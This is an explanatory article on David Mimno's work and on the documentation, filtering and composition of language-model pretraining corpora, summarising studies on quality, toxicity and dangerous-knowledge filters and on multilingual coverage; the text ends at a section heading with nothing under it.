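# David Mimno on documenting and reading the data that language models are trained on

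## Mimno's work with text collections and the record of his views

David Mimno is an associate professor at Cornell University, where he chairs the Department of Information Science. He works on machine learning and on ways of studying large text collections by computer. Since 2023, he and his students and colleagues have published several papers about the text used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of writing, which their makers choose and filter. The papers cover how the makers choose this writing and how much of a model's behavior it explains.

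### From classical texts to language models

Mimno came to the subject from digital libraries. According to eCornell's *Meet the Faculty & Experts*, he was head programmer of the Perseus Project at Tufts University, an online library of ancient Greek and Latin texts. In a Bluesky post, he recalled that in about 2003, as part of that work, he sliced the spines off a four-volume nineteenth-century translation of Pliny the Elder's *Natural History* so that it could go online. Readers had cut open only the first 100 pages of that copy in the previous 150 years.

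In a 2018 interview with New for the Center for Data Innovation, *5 Q's for David Mimno, Assistant Professor at Cornell University*, he explained why he left Perseus. Perseus gave people access to texts linked to dictionaries, grammars and maps. Mimno wanted to go further and use machine learning to offer "new ways of exploring collections." He took a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and described his research goal there, in the VideoLectures profile *David Mimno*, as helping people work with "large, unfamiliar text collections."

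His main tool for this was the topic model. Given a collection of documents and a number of topics chosen by the user, say 50, it finds 50 groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is then $\sum_k \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}$, where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\phi_{kw}$ is the probability of the word within that topic. The program estimates both quantities from word counts alone. In a newspaper archive, one topic might give high probability to "inning," "pitcher" and "bat"; a person looks at the list, recognizes baseball, and opens the articles where that topic is strongest. Boyd-Graber, Hu and Mimno (2017), in *Applications of Topic Models*, presented the method as a way for one person to deal with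 millions of documents.

Many of Mimno's users encountered topic models through Mallet, a free software package. Andrew McCallum, his doctoral adviser, wrote it with contributions from Mimno and others, and Mimno later became its chief maintainer. He told New that most research code requires data in a particular numerical format and offers little help converting it, while Mallet does somewhat more of the conversion. Maintaining the package also showed him "what people are really doing" with text.

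In 2020 Mimno helped found a project that offers tutorials and workshops on language models to scholars of literature and history. It took its name from BERT, an influential language model of 2018, and is now called AI for Humanists. Its first public workshop drew 200 registrations. The project's three directors, Wilkens, Mimno and Walsh, described its aims in *BERT for Humanists*, a successful application to the National Endowment for the Humanities. The application includes an example of why users should be careful about trusting these models. A model named T5 translated "my house is full of" into German as "mein Haus ist voll von," then produced the same German words when asked for Italian. The directors also observed that only a handful of companies and governments could build such models, and that the training data "remain difficult to inspect in full."

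### How a web crawl becomes a pretraining corpus

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text usually comes from the web, and turning web pages into a corpus is called data curation.

It starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Other programs then strip out menus, advertisements and code to leave plain text. Much of what remains is spam or gibberish, so the builders filter it. In a Stanford lecture, Held, in *Data, Data, and Data*, described three common ways of doing so:

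- Researchers write rules for what good text looks like. A rule might drop pages with too few complete sentences. The builders of RefinedWeb and FineWeb, two public corpora, worked this way.
- A small language model learns from a set of good documents, and the builders discard web pages that it finds improbable. Meta used this approach for its first Llama model.
- The builders take a slow or costly judgment of quality and train a small, fast program to imitate it across the whole crawl. Held's examples include the later Llama models.

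The second and third methods produce what researchers often call a quality filter, a program that keeps documents resembling a reference set that someone has chosen as good. A page can fail the filter because it is badly written or just because it is unlike the examples.

The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated documents. The web is full of copies, many slightly altered, and *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) gives several reasons to remove them. Repetition makes models perform worse and raises privacy risks. Copies of test questions in the training text also make it hard to tell what a model can do, since it may have seen the answers. Finally, the builders decide on a mixture. A corpus may hold far more web text than books, but they can show the model each book several times and each web page once. In *Tutorial*, a lecture on data mixing, Chen (2025) notes that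 every leading laboratory has teams constantly working on new training datasets.

Builders measure training text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. A table in the course Berkeley CS 288 (2026) lists 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model, from 2023, and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Companies rarely give details of their data, and even developers who release a model openly often withhold its training text, according to MIT CSAIL's *The OLMo Cookbook*, the announcement of a 2025 talk by a speaker from the Allen Institute for AI.

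The growth in text collections since Mimno worked at Perseus is easiest to see in Latin. Burns and his co-authors describe a repository of training text advertised as containing 34 billion Latin tokens, more than 5,000 times the size of a collection of classical Latin such as Perseus. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish the smaller collection in under two months. If each token is counted as a word, the larger one would take more than 700 years, and the Qwen3 corpus would take hundreds of thousands of years.

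### Reading, measuring, documenting and attributing

People who call for more attention to training data can mean different kinds of work. Suppose a pretraining corpus contains 2,000 poems gathered from several websites.

A person reading the poems might notice that one site has printed Emily Dickinson without her dashes, or that a page labeled "sonnet" is an advertisement for greeting cards. The great advantage of reading is that a person can find such faults without having suspected them. The drawback is that the reader will see only a small part of any modern corpus and has to decide which part.

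Measuring means running a program over all 2,000 poems, for example to count the poems by each poet, find duplicates, or compute how many poems a quality filter would remove. A topic model is also a measurement. A program covers the whole collection but measures only what someone has thought to check, and researchers usually have to go back to the poems to find out what caused a surprising result.

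The builders of the collection document it by writing down where the poems came from, when they gathered them, what they removed and why. They could do this accurately without reading the poems. A scholar who had read all of them still could not learn why the builders didn't use some other website unless the builders had recorded the reason.

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training documents led a model to produce a given output, such as the line "Because I could not stop for Death." One could in principle remove Dickinson's poem, retrain the model and see whether the line became less likely. Retraining costs too much to repeat for every document, so attribution methods estimate the effect instead. Removing one copy of the poem may change almost nothing if hundreds of other pages quote the line. Attribution generally requires access to the training data, and Heineman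 (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, lists it among the uses of Olmo, a family of models that the Allen Institute releases along with their training data. Without that access, researchers can still probe a model from outside, as D'Souza and Mimno did in *The Chatbot and the Canon* by asking ChatGPT for poems.

### Testing the routine steps

Long before the papers on language models, Mimno's group regularly tested steps in preparing text that other researchers took for granted. Mimno did much of this work with Alexandra Schofield, who completed a doctorate under him in 2019.

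One such step is stemming, in which a program cuts off word endings so that "apple" and "apples" count as the same word. Researchers often did this before training a topic model because they assumed it would help. In *Comparing Apples to Apple* (2016), Schofield and Mimno tested several stemmers by training models on several collections. Stemming did not meaningfully improve how well the models predicted text or whether a topic's top words belonged together, and it could make the topics less stable. A topic model groups words that occur in the same documents, so it will often put "apple" and "apples" together without stemming.

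Stopwords are words such as "the" and "of" that researchers delete because they reveal little about a document's subject. Many scholars extend the list by hand for each new collection, which takes time and depends on their own sense of which words matter. In *Pulling Out the Stops*, Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017) found little benefit from deleting anything beyond the most frequent words. Deleting more makes the topics look tidier, but training on the full text and hiding the unwanted words when displaying the topics has much the same effect. The paper favors this approach as more transparent, because the words stay in the data and anyone can see which ones the researcher hid.

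Schofield, Thompson and Mimno studied the third step, deduplication, in *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models* (2017). They added different amounts and kinds of repeated text to collections and measured the effect on two methods of finding themes. Both methods tolerated a little repetition, but heavy repetition of one part of a collection could obscure the meaningful patterns in the rest. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* later cited this paper as evidence that duplicates harm performance, which is true of heavy duplication but omits the finding that a little does no great damage.

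These experiments used topic models and similar methods, which are far smaller than today's language models and mostly ignore word order. Their results do not show how stemming or duplication would affect a chatbot, but the same procedure can be applied to language models. Researchers prepare several versions of a collection that differ in a single step, train a model on each, and compare the results. Longpre, Yauney, Reif and colleagues, including Mimno, did this with language models in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024).

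Mimno also studied word embeddings with his student Maria Antoniak. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts are close together, and social scientists had begun to infer cultural attitudes from these distances. Antoniak and Mimno (2018) showed in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* that including or excluding particular documents could substantially change a word's nearest neighbors, especially in small collections. They advised researchers never to rely on one embedding, and to average over many, each trained on a different random sample of the documents.

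Three years later, the same pair studied the word lists, known as seeds, that researchers use to measure bias. To test an embedding for gender bias, a researcher might take one list with "she," "woman" and "daughter" and another with "he," "man" and "son," and check which list is closer to "nurse." The result depends on the words in the lists. A list of first names meant to represent an ethnic group, for instance, may also reflect age or class, and the measurement will then mix these together. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected the seeds from earlier studies and recorded where each came from and what reasons its makers gave. It then used three English-language collections to show how features of the seeds could alter the result. Researchers often borrowed lists made for other settings, and Antoniak and Mimno concluded that seeds had to be documented and evaluated before anyone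 relied on them for sensitive measurements.

*Bad Seeds* is about lists of a few dozen words rather than pretraining corpora, but it describes a similar problem. Someone makes a choice for a particular purpose, other people reuse the product, and the reasons for the choice are lost.

### What Mimno has said himself

Mimno wrote very little of this record alone. *David M. Mimno*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists more than 100 entries from 2004 to 2025, counting preprints separately. He is the sole author of only two of these works, a study of households in Pompeii and a study of a century of classics journals. Both appeared by 2012, well before large language models.

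Mimno's own statements are mostly short or come from interviews. His conversation with New is the fullest, and it treats data mainly as material for scholarship. Counting words, he said, is "an incredibly good representation, as limited as it is." He argued that machine learning researchers have an incentive to seek novelty and complexity, while a historian who wants to convince others should prefer methods that are simple, reliable and easy to explain. He was also interested in what errors can reveal. If a program that dates novels puts a book in the wrong century, one can learn something about the book by looking at which features caused the error. That is a reason to go back from a statistic to the text, and it fits the later papers well, but Mimno was talking about novels and did not mention documenting training corpora.

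Three years earlier he was a guest on a machine learning podcast, and Robohub's *Talking Machines* (2015) gives the subject of his episode as the digital humanities. A talk recorded while he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton is closer in subject to the experiments with Schofield. According to the Journal of Digital Humanities' *David Mimno*, he went through the choices in training a topic model and how each affects speed and topic quality.

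In early 2026, Mimno offered an explanation on Bluesky for why language models get citations wrong, calling them "interpolation machines." When asked a programming question, a model can blend several posts from its training data that each nearly answer it into one that does. Blending fails for references, because combining two real articles produces a citation to an article that does not exist. The post was a quick explanation and reported no experiment.

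Mimno's more recent appearances add little on training data. In 2024 he joined a conference panel, which Martin, Ridge and colleagues announced in *Reinventions and Responsibilities in the Age of AI* as a discussion of the role of the digital humanities. In June 2025 he led a class on AI for Humanists, and students were to bring him two questions, according to the plan for the day, *AI for Humanists Session and Data Physicalization* (2025). No talk or interview has been found in which Mimno makes a case for reading training corpora in full.

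The arguments about training data come almost entirely from papers Mimno co-wrote, and his part in them varies. He is the tenth of eleven authors on the *Pretrainer's Guide*. On the papers with Schofield he is listed last, the position computer scientists usually give to the senior researcher who supervised the work. His name on a paper is good evidence that he stands behind its findings, but it does not show that he chose the wording of any particular sentence.

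## Testing the choices made when training data is filtered

Some developers of language models don't disclose how they prepared their training text. Others list the steps they took, but rarely explain why they chose them or what effect the steps had. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) criticized these omissions and reported experiments that measured some of the undocumented effects. Mimno was a co-author, and the team worked at MIT, Cornell, Google and OpenAI. The final version appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2024.

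Their evidence for the complaint is a table of 17 well-known models, from BERT to the first Llama. The builders of all 17 used some kind of quality filter, and four teams also filtered for toxicity. Only two teams made their full training data public. Eight used public sources but did not release the final mixture, and seven kept their data private. An appendix collects what the builders disclosed about each filter, which is often a single phrase. For XLNet, it is "heuristics to aggressively filter out short or low-quality articles." A reader can't learn from this how short an article had to be, or whether removing it helped. One exception is GLaM, a Google model whose builders reported that filtering improved its performance.

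Longpre and colleagues call the result "documentation debt," a term from earlier research for the backlog that builds up when people use datasets without a record of their contents and the reasons for choosing them. Later builders then copy choices that nobody has tested. On a poster about the paper, Longpre and colleagues add that researchers often repeat expensive experiments because others did not disclose their results.

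### How the experiments worked

The method resembles the one Schofield and Mimno had used to test stemming. Longpre and colleagues started from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 comes from a 2019 web crawl, and the Pile combines 22 sources, including books, medical papers, computer code and court opinions. After removing near-duplicates, they varied the year of collection, the strictness of a quality or toxicity filter, or the sources included.

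They trained 28 models from scratch in this way. Each had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns, and the training settings work out to about 185 billion tokens per model. They then finetuned the models, training them further on examples of a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage. They used the same examples and the same test for all the models in a comparison, so any consistent difference in scores should come from the pretraining text.

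The test for toxic output used the models without finetuning. Each model generated continuations for a set of prompts (25 per prompt in the main test), and a program scored the continuations for toxicity.

### What the two filters measure

The quality filter was a simple classifier that Google had already used for GLaM and PaLM. It was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites from other text by the words they contain. It scores each document from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality). Longpre and colleagues tried four cutoffs, removing every document that scored above each one. The loosest cutoff, 0.975, removed 9% of C4, and the strictest, 0.7, removed 54%.

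For toxicity they used Perspective, a service from the Google unit Jigsaw, which trained it on online forum comments that people had labeled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Its score also runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that is more likely to be toxic. They tried five cutoffs from 0.95 down to 0.3. A document that scores 0.6 would be kept with a cutoff of 0.7 but removed with a cutoff of 0.5, and about a tenth of C4 falls between those two cutoffs. Perspective's documentation recommends cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, so a developer who reports only "we removed toxic text" could have used any of a wide range of cutoffs.

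They also trained models on data from inverse filters, which remove the best-scoring documents instead of the worst.

Longpre and colleagues stress that they use "quality" and "toxic" only for text that triggers one of the classifiers, whatever a human reader would think of it. The two labels often apply to the same text. Books in the Pile had the most profane and sexual content of any source and also scored high for quality, presumably because novels contain both well-edited sentences and strong language. Medical papers, academic papers and code scored low for quality because they don't look much like Wikipedia or a novel. The paper also cites an earlier finding that scores from GPT-3's quality filter did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim and tended to favor language from wealthier zip codes.

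### The age of the text

To test the effect of the data's age, Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from web crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They trained models on each version and tested them on five tasks with dated examples from news, Twitter and scientific papers.

One task was to identify political affiliation from tweets. Longpre and colleagues report on their poster that the model pretrained on text up to 2013 averaged 82.7% on tweets from 2012, while the 2022 model averaged 79.4%. On tweets from 2021, the 2022 model did better, averaging 76.8% to the 2013 model's 74.9%.

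Across the five tasks, scores fell by an average of about 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. They fell by about 2.8 points for each year between the finetuning examples and the test. But developers can replace finetuning examples cheaply, while replacing the pretraining text means training the model again. Finetuning on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the loss caused by the pretraining gap. That loss was steeper when the test was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older.

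This complicates comparisons between models. An old model may do badly on a new test partly because of its age, and a new model may do slightly worse than it should on an old test. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish the distribution of their pretraining text over time. In a second set of models with only 20 million parameters, scores fell by an average of less than 0.1 points a year. Larger models may be more sensitive to dates, but results from two sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

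### What filtering changed

The table below gives Longpre and colleagues' main results for C4. The last three columns show the percentage change relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Share of C4 kept | Question answering | Toxic output | Identifying toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score above 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 | +7.3 | −0.1 |
| Quality score above 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
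| Quality score above 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 | +9.6 | +1.8 |
| Highest-quality text (inverse filter) | 73% | −3.1 | +9.7 | −0.9 |
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
| Least toxic text (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 | +15.6 | +1.4 |

Toxicity filtering made models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at answering questions and at recognizing toxic text, which matters to anyone building a content moderation tool. Having less text to learn from may explain some of this loss, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't explain all of it. The quality filter at 0.9 removed slightly more of C4 than the toxicity filter at 0.5, yet it improved question answering.

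Quality filtering raised performance even when it removed more than half the corpus, but it also raised toxic output. The evidence for the increase in toxicity is weaker than it appears in the table. The toxicity measure averages three tests, and much of the increase comes from one that uses prompts about gender, race and religion. On that test, the rate for unfiltered C4 is 3.4% in one comparison and 3.9% in another, each with a margin of error of at least 0.6 points. Measured against the higher rate, the largest increase from removing low-quality text falls from 11% to about 6%. Toxicity filtering reduced toxic output by far too much for this discrepancy to matter.

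The gains from quality filtering were also hard to predict. Books scored among the highest for quality, yet every cutoff made models worse at questions about books, by 2.2% to 6.7%. The loosest cutoff improved answers to academic questions by 6.4%, even though academic text scored low. Each result is weak evidence on its own, because the book questions came from a single dataset and the academic gain disappeared at the next stricter cutoff. Still, a builder who looked only at the filter's scores would have guessed wrong in both cases.

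### Which sources mattered

For the last set of experiments, Longpre and colleagues sorted the Pile into nine groups of sources and trained nine models, each without one group. Removing the general web crawl, which was 27% of the data, lowered question-answering performance by 4.8% on average. Removing books, which were 7%, lowered it by 2.7%. The size of the groups alone doesn't explain these drops, because removing code, which was 19% of the data, lowered performance by 0.1%.

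A specialized source sometimes helped with its own subject. Without medical papers, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%. But removing the academic papers did not lower scores on academic questions, while removing the web crawl lowered them by 5.9%, probably because a broad crawl already covers many academic topics. Longpre and colleagues advise builders to include as many sources as they can and to put most effort into collecting more books and varied web pages. These sources also contributed most to toxic output. Leaving out books, for example, reduced it by 6.2%.

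### From the results to disclosure

These experiments support disclosure because filtering changes a model in ways that finetuning does not undo, so people who use the model inherit those changes. Users also cannot easily work out the effects for themselves, even when they know what the text is like. In a separate study, Mimno's group directly tested whether resemblance between training text and a task predicts performance. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers treat a filtering policy as a setting of the model, like the others they choose before training. They also point out that every filter involves a value judgment about what a model should learn from.

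This part of the paper is probably closest to Mimno's own view. The contribution statement lists him as a primary advisor who helped with the analysis, framing and writing, "particularly discussion of key take-aways and recommendations," though it does not attribute any single recommendation to him.

The argument is strongest for the simplest facts, such as the name of a filter, its cutoff and the share of text it removed, which a developer can publish with almost no effort. Reporting the filter's effect is harder, because someone must train at least one more model without it. Longpre and colleagues planned all their experiments in advance because they could not afford to repeat them. They also concede that nobody can try all possible filtering policies the way engineers try values of a single number. A large developer could still publish the results of trials on small models, which would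 spare others from repeating them.

It is unclear how far the numbers apply to current models. The models tested were small even for 2023, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on nearly 200 times as many tokens. All the text was English. The tests mostly measured models after finetuning on one task, whereas people now usually give instructions to a general model. Longpre and colleagues only suspect that the results carry over. Perspective can also change without notice, so the same text may get a different score later. We therefore can't expect a cutoff of 0.5 to lower a 2026 model's question-answering performance by exactly 2%. But uncertainty about the size of the effect is not a good reason for developers to keep their own measurements private.

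### Newer studies of quality filters

Many builders of training datasets now use quality filters that imitate the ratings of a slower judge. For FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus, the judge was a large language model that rated how educational a sample of pages was.

A page's "quality" score can depend on its writing style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. All three filters they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and roughly 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the filter, went from failing to passing. These figures are approximate because the rewriting may have introduced some errors. Human readers of 100 pages also gave lower educational ratings than the language model had, by an average of 0.77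 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the older kind, which compares web pages with a reference set. An ideal classifier of this kind gives document $x$ the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of the document in the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}$ is its probability in the web crawl. Here a higher score is better. Suppose one page has a probability of 4 in both, in some tiny unit. It scores 0.5. A second page has a probability of 2 in the reference set and 0.2 in the crawl, so it scores about 0.91. The second page wins although the first is more typical of the reference set. The filter therefore rewards a page for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for resembling the good examples.

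In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments with small models, stricter filtering generally improved scores on science questions, but with most reference sets it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference texts. This may help explain why, in the *Pretrainer's Guide*, a filter that favored books made answers about books worse, though Nait Saada and colleagues did not test that case.

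A quality filter can also change what a corpus is about. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. The FineWeb-Edu filter changed the proportions of both. When they copied the new proportions without using the filter to choose individual pages, they kept up to 84% of its improvement in test scores. Copying the proportions worked much less well with another popular filter. A developer who reports using a quality filter may have greatly changed the corpus's subject matter without reporting or even noticing the change.

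### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers also filter to keep a model from learning something harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, more than four times the size of those in the *Pretrainer's Guide*. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

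The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant text, and the filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

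This looks more encouraging than the toxicity results in the *Pretrainer's Guide*, where filtering made output less toxic but weakened performance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well against precise knowledge found in few documents, and less well against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any part of the data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports the point about general tendencies. Adding 10% toxic data to pretraining raised a model's toxicity score from 41.4 to 49.5, but made later methods for reducing toxicity more effective. One of these methods, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates text, lowered the score to about 16. This fits the advice in the *Pretrainer's Guide* to let models learn to recognize toxic text in pretraining and deal with toxic output afterward.

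*Deep Ignorance* also shows that the complaint about disclosure still applied in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it or how they checked the result. The researchers released their own code and models but withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution, which suggests a reasonable limit on openness.

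Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, disclosed more than usual when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights by November 4. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81%, still far above the 33.3% of its predecessor, Kimi K3.

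Moonshot AI removed the material from two stages of training that came after the original pretraining, and kept general coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so this was not a pretraining filter in the strict sense. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later training that shapes a pretrained model's behavior. The effect may have been so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* because the original pretraining had already happened, and because a model that is good at programming has much of what it needs to attack software.

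Moonshot said it made its choice to avoid pushing the hacking abilities of freely available models past those of the best closed ones, and it reported a measured effect. Longpre and colleagues found such reasons and measurements missing in 2023. But the announcement has no details about the training data, as Maier notes, and outsiders cannot check the comparison because the test is internal.

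## What the documentation of a training corpus should contain

The *Pretrainer's Guide* asks developers to publish details such as a filter's cutoff and its effect on test scores. These describe what someone did to a corpus but give little idea of the texts in it. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) also want a record of the texts, including who wrote them, when, and how they reached the corpus. Mimno is listed last of the paper's eight authors, all humanities researchers with long experience of computing. Together they make eight claims about generative AI, two of which bear directly on documentation: that not all training data is equivalent, and that openness is not an easy fix.

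### What developers know about their data

Klein and colleagues begin by complaining that developers treat training text as a uniform resource, like oil, where one document is as good as another and each matters mainly for its effect on a model's performance.

In 2026, not all developers treat training text as interchangeable. Marin, an open project that trains language models, sorts its text into 40 topics and five levels of quality, which makes 200 groups. According to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026), the team ran more than 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to draw on each group. But the team judged each mixture by its benchmark scores, and still treated documents within a group as interchangeable.

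The paper's next premise is that developers rarely disclose what their corpora contain or why they chose particular sources. Klein and colleagues call this documentation debt, a term they take from a 2021 paper by Bandy and Vincent. Longpre and colleagues also complained of it. The best-known remedy is the datasheet, a standard set of questions that Gebru and colleagues proposed for the makers of a dataset to answer. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues point out that many of these questions suit smaller, labeled datasets, and they call for documentation designed for pretraining corpora. One of the datasheet questions, for example, asks whether each item has a label, which makes little sense for a web crawl.

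Klein and colleagues also write that most developers "have not cared to understand their training data in depth." This is the weakest of the three premises, because it is about motives, and outsiders can't tell a developer that studied its data and published nothing from one that never looked. The case for documentation doesn't depend on this premise, though, because other researchers can't study how the finer features of the text affect a model if developers keep what they know to themselves.

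### A record for one book

Klein and colleagues suggest several remedies, including richer metadata (structured facts about each text) and a history of the dataset that explains the conditions in which people made it. They also suggest the data essay, a longer account of a dataset's historical context, how its makers selected the contents, and its limitations.

For a collection of books, they would record each title, publication date, genre, author and provenance, and perhaps the author's race, gender and geography. They also discuss *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay, as an example of how much a scholar must know to read a text well. The table fills in their list for that book and adds an entry for dialect.

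| Field | Entry | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Title and date | *Constab Ballads*, 1912 | Count the poems as writing from 1912, whatever year a website posted them |
| Genre and language | Poetry in a historical Jamaican dialect | Check how many dialect books a quality filter removed |
| Author | Claude McKay, Jamaican-American | See whose writing the collection contains |
| Provenance | The library, website or shadow library that supplied the file | Find out whether the builders had a lawful copy |

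A shadow library distributes books without permission. A data essay could also describe what happened to the text before it entered the corpus. McKay's dialect is full of elisions and diacritical marks. A scanning program might drop some of them, and a model would then learn from altered lines.

No one could fill in such a record by hand for millions of books, but library catalogs already hold titles and dates, and Klein and colleagues cite a project that improved the metadata for millions of volumes partly by computer. Race and gender are harder to record, because a program that guessed them from names would run into the problem Antoniak and Mimno described in *Bad Seeds*, where lists of names could reflect age or class as well as ethnicity. Web pages are harder still, since many have no clear author or date. The full record therefore seems realistic for books and newspapers, but most of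 a web crawl will need a much less detailed one.

Klein and colleagues think no dataset can be representative of humanity, and they advise builders to stop trying to make one and to describe whose perspectives their choices favor.

### Languages missing from the reports

Two studies from Mimno's group show how little outsiders can infer about a corpus when developers don't describe it. The researchers wanted to know whether Chinese companies had trained their models on the more than 100 languages that people in China speak.

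*How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues, 2024) compared six open models from Chinese companies with the American Llama 3 and the French Mistral on 18 languages. It also examined the developers' technical reports, three of which mentioned multilingual coverage but named only English and Mandarin. The Chinese models had much the same strengths and weaknesses as the other two, and both groups did better in languages with more speakers. The study found no sign of a consistent policy for or against linguistic diversity.

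The first author, now publishing as Andrea Wen-Yi Wang, followed this with a larger study. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) compared six Chinese and four Western models on 21 language variants. The three researchers reasoned that Chinese developers have easier access to text in languages such as Uyghur and Kazakh. If the developers had used that text, their models should outperform Western ones in those languages.

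One of their measures was information parity, which compares how well a model predicts an English sentence and its translation into language $L$:

$$\text{IP}(L)=\frac{\text{NLL}(\text{English sentence})}{\text{NLL}(\text{translation into }L)}$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) adds up how improbable each token is under the model, so a lower total means better prediction. If the English sentence totals 60 and the Uyghur translation 120, the parity is 0.5. Using the sentence total matters because models often split one language into many more tokens than another.

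The average scores of the Chinese and Western models had a correlation of about 0.93 across languages. The Chinese models were clearly better at Mandarin, but both groups did badly on Chinese minority languages. In another test, the researchers asked models to name the language of a text. All the models were bad at recognizing Kazakh, and most could not recognize Uyghur. Llama 3, from the United States, did best on Uyghur.

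The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any model will do better in French than in Tibetan because there is far more French to learn from, and only three of the 18 variants in that test were Chinese minority languages. Two developers could treat those three quite differently, and the correlation could still be high. The direct comparisons on minority languages are more informative, though they cover only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

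Wang and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that developers everywhere aim at the same, mostly English benchmarks and share training resources. But the scores would also fit a company that collected Uyghur text and then removed it with a quality filter. The developers' reports don't settle which explanation is right. DeepSeek's report describes "multilingual coverage beyond English and Chinese" without naming the other languages, and for several models the researchers had to rely on the report for an earlier version. A list of languages with the number of tokens in each, before and after filtering, would largely settle it.

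### Describing, releasing and having permission

A developer could publish such a list without publishing the corpus. People often use "open" to describe publishing either one, and sometimes also to describe text that a developer has permission to use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable releases of open models, none of which included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

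Klein and colleagues describe several cases in which access to data does not imply permission to use it. Fan fiction writers post stories about existing characters on the open web, where any crawler can collect them, but many write for close-knit communities and expect some privacy. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization in New Zealand, uses a license that keeps its language model and training data under Māori control. Outsiders may learn much about such a collection without having any right to use it.

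HathiTrust, a library of more than 18 million digitized books, lets scholars analyze copyrighted books through derived data and controlled computing environments without giving them the texts. According to Klein and colleagues, this service will close at the end of 2026.

They advise researchers to ask whose knowledge a dataset represents, whether they have authority to use it, and whether the work might cause harm. They also acknowledge that leaving material out has a drawback, since later scholars can't use a model to study a community if the model has learned nothing from that community's writing.

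Marin's builders describe their data thoroughly but don't republish it. Their public catalog gives the source, version, license and size of 152 datasets, and their software downloads each one from whoever maintains it. If a maintainer removes documents because an author has opted out, later downloads won't include them. Held concedes that this makes the corpus impossible to reproduce exactly. Marin accepts only datasets with permissive licenses or explicit permission for model training. But most of the text comes from a few very large datasets built from general web crawls, and the compiler of a web crawl can't give permission on behalf of everyone whose pages are in it.

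### Trade secrets, lawsuits and misuse

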